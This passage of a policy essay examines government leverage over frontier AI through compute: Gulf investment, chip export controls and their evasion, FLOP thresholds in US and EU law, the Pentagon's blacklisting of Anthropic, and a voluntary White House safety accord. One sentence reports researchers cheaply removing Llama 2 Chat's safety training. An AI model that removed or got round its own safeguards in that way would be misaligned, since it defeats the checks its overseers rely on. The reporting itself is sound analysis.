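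These stakes brought few votes. No Gulf fund had a seat on OpenAI's or Anthropic's board when it invested, and Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters. Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024, but in a staff memo that *Wired* published in July 2025, Dario Amodei defended seeking Gulf investment. He wanted it to be purely financial so that the investors would gain little leverage. A fund can still have influence without votes, since a laboratory that hopes it will invest again has a reason to keep it content.

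The Gulf states have attracted large AI data centre projects. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre within a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company with close ties to the ruling family, is building the data centre, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the full data centre would cost about four-fifths of the $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for its AI Arsenal. In Saudi Arabia, Humain and xAI agreed in November 2025 to build a 500-megawatt data centre and to offer Grok across the kingdom.

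These sites depend on export licences for their chips as well as on the shares. The American government negotiated the licences alongside promises of Gulf investment in the United States. In November 2025 the American government approved up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each for G42 and Humain. Each allocation has roughly the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Much of the computing in Abu Dhabi will serve American companies and their customers, so hosting a data centre doesn't give the Emirati government control of the models that run there.

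### State support on a yearly scale

Official totals cover different numbers of years, so they are hard to compare. The table spreads the British, European and Indian programmes and the two chip programmes evenly over five years, although actual payments will be less regular.

| Support | Yearly amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | $0.24 billion | $1.2 billion over five years |
| UK AI Research Resource | $0.3 billion | £1 billion over five years |
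| US Department of Energy, all AI | $0.9 billion | fiscal 2026 appropriation |
| EU gigafactories, public share | $2.3 billion | €10 billion, if the next EU budget provides it |
| US chip factory grants | $7.8 billion | $39 billion over five years |
| China's third Big Fund | $9.5 billion | ¥344 billion over five years |
| US write-offs for servers | about $12 billion | the estimate above |
| All Chinese state AI investment | up to $56 billion | Bank of America, 2025 |
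| **Nine largest cloud companies** | **$957 billion** | TrendForce forecast for 2026 |

Even with the high Chinese estimate, the public sums come to about $80 billion a year, or 8% of the cloud companies' spending. This leaves out the Big Fund, which may overlap with the Chinese estimate. The 8% figure overstates the public share in one way, because the chip grants pay for factories, which the cloud companies' figure excludes. But it also omits the 35% tax credit, state tax breaks and the Gulf sites. Adding them would raise the public share but still leave it far below the private one.

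The largest American subsidies in the table also don't give the government any computing capacity of its own. Chip companies receive the grants, hyperscalers get most of the benefit of the write-off, and both decide for themselves what to build.

### Arguments over public investment

Research access is the most convincing reason to spend public money on computers. Marciniak argues that nobody is entitled to unlimited computing, but that universities need enough to check companies' claims and look for risks without depending on the companies they are examining. NAIRR's pilot only partly meets that standard, since it relies on donations from Nvidia and Microsoft. The sums needed are fairly modest, because a team studying how an open-weight model behaves doesn't have to train a rival to GPT-6. Thousands of chips are plenty for many such projects.

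Governments that want to test models for dangerous capabilities, or run them on secret data, also have security reasons to use machines they control. This work, too, requires far less computing capacity than training frontier models.

Independence from foreign suppliers is a much more expensive goal, and the current plans achieve only part of it. The EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Gigafactories would at least place the machines under European law. But the Commission has signed letters of intent to secure chips from AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so the United States could still restrict supply. The tender also allows American hyperscalers to be anchor customers, the large early customers whose contracts make a site viable, and to run their own services there outside the site's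 sovereignty rules. Open Future objects that the companies best able to make the sites financially viable are the ones whose dominance the policy is supposed to reduce.

The critics are right that the planned sites are too small for frontier AI. Non-binding slides from June 2026, published by the Polish government on gov.pl, give minimum sizes for the seven sites that total the equivalent of 220,000 H100s in the first phase and 600,000 in the second. The second total is half of Colossus 2's current capacity. At $2 per chip-hour, the seven fully expanded sites would supply about $10.5 billion of computing a year, while Anthropic spent on R&D compute at a rate of about $12 billion a year in the first half of 2026. Public buyers would be entitled to only part of the sites' computing time, and they would divide it among many users.

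Delay makes this worse, because AI chips lose value quickly. If a site opened in 2028 with chips from 2026, the chips would already have lost more than half their value. The European scheme reduces this risk for taxpayers, since the public pays only once a site is working. But it leaves the companies with a larger risk, which may discourage them from bidding.

A large part of any spending on AI computers also goes to chipmakers, above all Nvidia, which earns very high margins. Universities can't avoid this because they can't make their own chips, but public support is harder to justify when the buyer would have bought the chips anyway. Marciniak proposes judging support partly by its additionality, meaning how much it brings about that would not otherwise have happened. The American write-off does badly on this test. Hyperscalers' spending was on course to double in a year, so a discount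 of around 2% is unlikely to have persuaded many of them to build. A few hundred million dollars for university computing would probably change much more, because universities can't raise the money from customers or investors.

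## What the change did to governments' leverage over AI

Governments pay only a small share of the cost of frontier AI, but they may still have power over it. The leading models depend on chips, buildings and power lines, and states are used to counting, licensing and confiscating physical objects like these. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes compute the most promising input through which to govern AI.

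### The argument from compute

The argument has five premises:

1. Frontier models need a great deal of compute, so whoever controls compute can influence who builds them.
2. Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and the building that holds it usually shows up in satellite images.
3. Compute is excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the American government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method.
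4. Compute is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and compare their speeds, which is much harder to do with talent.
5. Few companies make it. In 2024 TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits.

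Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same four properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | high | low | low | medium | low |
| Excludable | high | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Quantifiable | high | medium | medium | low | low |
| Few suppliers | high | low | medium | medium | high |

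They conclude that governments could see who is building advanced AI, steer chips toward some projects and away from others, and stop projects that break the rules. Their examples range from making cloud companies report very large customers to designing chips that stop working when a digital licence expires. They call controls built into the hardware "highly speculative", and they warn that governments could also use such powers for surveillance or to entrench whoever holds them.

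The premise that frontier AI needs a lot of compute has held up fairly well, since laboratories with small budgets have mostly trailed the leaders by some months. Sastry and colleagues expected this, arguing that better methods make any fixed level of ability cheaper to reach, while the highest level at a given date stays expensive. But a government may care about a fixed level, because a model that can help make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a stronger model exists.

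It is easier to detect a data center than to find out what its chips are doing. Satellite pictures helped Epoch AI estimate the size of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, but they can't show whether chips are training a model or answering customers. Outsiders may not even know who is using the chips, as when Anthropic rents SpaceX's machines. A government can learn more by requiring cloud companies to report, but its legal power to do that normally ends at its borders.

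The concentration of chip suppliers also gives leverage to only a few governments. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands can each block a step in chip production that others cannot easily replace, so most other countries depend on them.

### Export controls on chips

American export controls are the largest test so far of whether a state can withhold compute. In October 2022, the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. The rule covered chips that were both very fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Precise limits like these are easy to enforce, but they also let manufacturers design chips that fall just outside them. Nvidia did this with the H800, which kept most of the H100's speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek bought it legally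 until the United States restricted it too a year later.

Nvidia next designed the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic but had fast memory, making it better suited to running models than training them. Washington restricted its sale in April 2025, which led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge, and relented in July. In August the government agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the considerably stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share, while Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits. In both cases, the government chose to give up some of its control over chip sales in exchange for money.

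Smuggling has weakened the controls but not defeated them. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would exceed the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, though chips scattered among many buyers can't train one large model. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced one case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Sastry and colleagues also point out that renting controlled chips from a cloud company is a simpler way around the rules.

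Controls were evaded even at the most concentrated step in the supply chain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to obtain about two million AI chip dies from TSMC, which was barred from making them for Huawei. Huawei's later production has depended more on SMIC, which has no EUV machines because the Dutch government has never licensed their export to China.

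It is hard to tell how much the controls delayed China, because nobody knows what Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. The size of the largest sites gives a rough measure. Colossus opened in 2024 with about 100,000 H100 chips, and two years later Huawei's site had the equivalent of only 81,000. By that measure, China was at least two years behind in building large machines, although its best open-weight models were only three or four months behind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. He had an obvious reason to complain, but his remark is consistent with the difference in the size of the sites.

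Export controls on chips seem to have slowed the growth of China's data centres much more than the progress of its models. Chinese developers partly compensated by using efficient methods, foreign or smuggled chips, and training on the output of American models. A ban on selling chips cannot fully prevent any of these. It might still matter more for running models than for training them, because serving hundreds of millions of users keeps chips in use every day.

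Restricting chip exports could also weaken American leverage in the long term. Sastry and colleagues warned that denying chips to China would strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain without American parts. The Chinese government has added to that incentive by discouraging companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the United States did allow. If Huawei eventually catches up, the United States will lose its leverage. Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips, so selling it more of them would have strengthened its laboratories without ending that effort.

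### Laws that start at a number of FLOP

Within their own borders, governments have used compute mainly as a threshold for deciding which models a law covers. This is convenient because a developer can calculate a model's training compute, in FLOP, before training begins, whereas no one can test the model's abilities until it exists.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | report training runs and safety tests to the government | revoked in January 2025 |
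| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | in force since January 2026 |

At the rental price used earlier, a training run at the European threshold costs about $14 million, a tenth of the cost of a run at California's threshold, so the European law applies to far more developers. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above the European threshold.

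The first way a capable model can fall below these thresholds is through more efficient training. If methods improve sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take less than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. At threefold a year, it would take just over two years. Models have already matched GPT-4 with less compute. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European threshold, while pretraining DeepSeek V3, a better model, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. European law would presume that GPT-4 poses a systemic risk but would not presume the same of V3.

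Sastry and colleagues reply that the strongest models will keep needing more compute, so a threshold will still cover them. That argument is now weaker for California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer because of a larger model. But SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer releases a model above the threshold, so developers can release important models without one.

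A model can gain ability by reasoning at the time of use, and the compute this takes doesn't count toward any training threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters needs 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. If it makes 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and picks the best, the user may get a much better answer, and the model uses 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, ten thousand times as much. One chip at the speed assumed earlier could do that in about half an hour.

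Distillation creates a similar gap, because most of the compute went into training the teacher. If a developer trains a student model on ten billion tokens from a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, generating those tokens takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.02% of the European threshold, so including it would barely change the student's total. A regulator could raise the total much more by also counting the teacher's training, but a foreign developer has little reason to admit which teacher it used.

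Developers can also change a finished model cheaply. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers spent $200 and used one chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. Thresholds aimed at large training runs would not cover work that uses so little compute.

The laws partly guard against this. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its abilities or reach justify it, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies according to how much they spend on AI research and development. That suits the way leading laboratories now work. Anthropic, for example, spent about $6 billion on R&D compute in six months, whatever the size of its individual runs. But the proposal would still not cover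 a company that follows the leaders while spending much less, such as DeepSeek.

The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year. For Anthropic in 2027, the maximum would be over $1 billion.

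The Trump administration also opposes American states' AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls a costly regime of varying state laws. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so in March 2026 the administration proposed that Congress override them. Congress had not done so by July, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals.

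### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

A government can also try to change a developer's conduct by threatening to stop buying. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. After months of talks failed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026.

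Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic and also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it, while Trump banned its products across the government. The order to contractors was potentially the most dangerous of these measures because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply most of Anthropic's computing, all hold Pentagon contracts. If strictly enforced, the order could have made them choose between the military and one of their largest customers. Because so few companies supply the compute, this would have given the government leverage over Anthropic that its own purchases did not.

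The courts split over the two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety, and also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

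Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Washington ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. It doesn't revive the order that would have cut Anthropic off from contractors altogether. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

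The Pentagon found that it could replace Claude, though not immediately. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and claimed that troops preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Another official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, but mostly blamed the limits of the government's platform, which didn't let users build agents.

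Anthropic kept its two restrictions. It told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, though a company suing for relief has reason to give a high figure. Its prospectus also warned investors that official actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

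Investors still bought more shares, at a higher price, than Anthropic had first planned to sell (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). The sale raised over 450 times the $200 million maximum value of the Pentagon contract the company had lost.

The share price reflects everything investors expected of Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether the shares would have sold for more without the designation. But the sale is good evidence that losing one customer, even the American military, could not cut the company off from money. The Pentagon could use its purchasing power to choose another supplier but not to rewrite Anthropic's rules, and a court impeded its attempt to go further. The case doesn't show whether other developers accepted terms they disliked because they had seen what happened to Anthropic.

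### What governments need from the companies

The Pentagon's trouble replacing one model is a small example of governments' dependence on the few companies that can supply frontier models or very large amounts of computing. A government that quarrels with several of them at once has no other suppliers. The Pentagon had good alternatives in 2026 because OpenAI, Google and xAI were all available. It would have had far fewer if one company had come to dominate the market.

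Governments also like the growth that data centres bring. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. The true contribution was smaller, because the country imports much of the equipment and some of the money would otherwise have been spent elsewhere. Still, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the investment as speeding up the economy and lifting share prices, which raised spending by richer households. A president who slowed construction would risk a weaker economy and a falling stock market before the next election.

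Companies can also use the choice of where to build as leverage. Marciniak points out that a few buyers can be large enough to affect a region's power grid plans while remaining free to go elsewhere. States and countries then compete for them with tax breaks and quick permits. But some places have become more demanding as problems appeared. Ireland's energy regulator adopted a new policy on connecting data centres because their rapid growth threatened the security of the country's electricity system, and limited grid capacity has delayed new housing in parts of London.

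A government can gain leverage over a company once the company has built a data centre. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how a mining or oil company can demand good terms before it invests, but loses bargaining power once it has spent its money on a mine or well it can't move. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. It applies only partly to data centres. The building and the power connection stay where they are, but the chips quickly lose their value, so a company that dislikes a new tax can put its next chips somewhere else.

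Lobbying gives companies influence over the rules. In May 2026 the White House drafted an order asking developers to give the government access to powerful new models for 90 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing it after industry figures objected, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. The 2 June version asked for only a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

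The best open-weight model was about 93 days behind the frontier in early December, so a 90-day review could have used up nearly all of a leader's advantage over rivals that did not wait, compared with about a third for a one-month review. The companies therefore had a serious commercial argument for a shorter review, and they had the access to officials to make it.

Even the weaker order moved toward more oversight. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. But the review is voluntary, and the government has kept its framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump in September to publish the framework.

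The companies don't all want the same rules. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, have funded Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports more regulation. This money draws attention to both positions, and few others in the debate can spend as much.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

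The bargaining became visible when Trump met the leading executives at the White House after a series of serious safety failures at AI companies. Two documents came out that day, and only one concerned the companies' conduct. The other, an executive order, makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order sets vocabulary for officials and places no duties on developers.

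The other document was a one-page accord that Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. The companies agreed to:

- run strong internal controls on their models
- hire an independent outside auditor to check whether those controls work
- give a committee of their board the job of reviewing both sets of reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of appointing about ten people to watch over it, but it has no penalties. Its strongest statement on legislation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

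Both sides gained something while giving up little. Trump could respond to public fear of AI with a pact signed by rival executives who seldom agree, and the companies avoided licences, deadlines and fines. They also got Trump's support for rapid data centre expansion despite local opposition, and he promised that they would benefit the communities around their sites, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

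The participants disagreed about what they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei had come to the White House four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. The government was treating the company as both a security risk and a partner, which suggests that it found Anthropic too important to exclude.

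The US government still had leverage over AI companies at the time of the accord. It could have asked Congress for binding audits, tied data centre permits to safety conditions or required cloud companies to report large training runs, but it tried none of these that day. The physical properties of compute make such measures possible, but a government that wants fast growth and a lead over China has strong reasons not to use them against its own companies.

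A voluntary promise may still constrain a company somewhat. If the company agrees to outside audits and then refuses them, legislators and journalists have a clear standard to hold it to. A Democratic majority in the House from January also makes the threat of a law more credible, although Trump could veto any bill. Ortutay lists a possible crackdown by the new Congress among investors' worries before Anthropic's share sale.

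### What investors learn and the public can use

Stock-market listings have created another, largely unintended, kind of oversight. A listed American company must publish audited accounts every year, unaudited ones every quarter and prompt notices of major events. Investors can sue if it misleads them. These duties apply regardless of how much compute its models use or who its customers are.

Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's finances comes from its prospectus. Ortutay reports from the filings that the company's commitments require it to spend $70 billion in the next 12 months alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, writes that the company also told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These disclosures help legislators, journalists and rivals as much as shareholders. People could also learn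 more about Anthropic's dealings with the government from the prospectus than from the government's own framework, which is confidential.

But securities law only protects investors from losing money through false information, so it doesn't cover harm the product does to everyone else. A company doesn't have to publish its training compute or the results of its tests for dangerous abilities unless they matter to the value of its shares. Warning investors about extinction may even help the company, since they will find it harder to claim later that they were misled.

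Shareholders also have little control. Anthropic's founders control most votes, so a pension fund that objects to the company's safety policy can only sell its shares or complain. Shareholders may press for faster growth anyway. According to Basu, Sam Altman cited that kind of concern when he said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Until OpenAI lists, the public will know less about it than about Anthropic.

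Disclosure therefore gives the public better information but only weak leverage over AI companies. It could become more useful if lawmakers also required, for example, that listed AI companies report their research compute and serious incidents in a common format. Private companies would need a separate rule.

### When an agency could withdraw a grant

In the 1970s, officials could curb AI research much more simply, by declining to fund it. DARPA needed no new law or finding of wrongdoing when it decided not to fund the second stage of its speech research. The laboratories had few customers and no investors, so a line of work could shrink within a year or two. British AI faced a similar threat after the Lighthill report.

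Governments' power to end AI research by withdrawing money was never complete, and it lasted only as long as nobody else would pay for the work. James and Janet Baker, for example, continued their speech research at IBM. Withdrawing money was also a poor way to control risk, because a funder that leaves a project usually stops getting information about it.

Public research agencies can still influence universities by cutting their funding, as the proposed cuts to the Department of Energy's science budget show, but they no longer have this power over frontier AI developers. Governments are left with laws, export licences, permits and purchases. Most of these take effect more slowly than ending a grant, and a wealthy company can challenge them in court. Some also reach much further. DARPA could not have stopped a foreign laboratory from buying computers by cutting a grant at Stanford, but an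 American rule in 2022 changed which chips every laboratory in China could legally buy.
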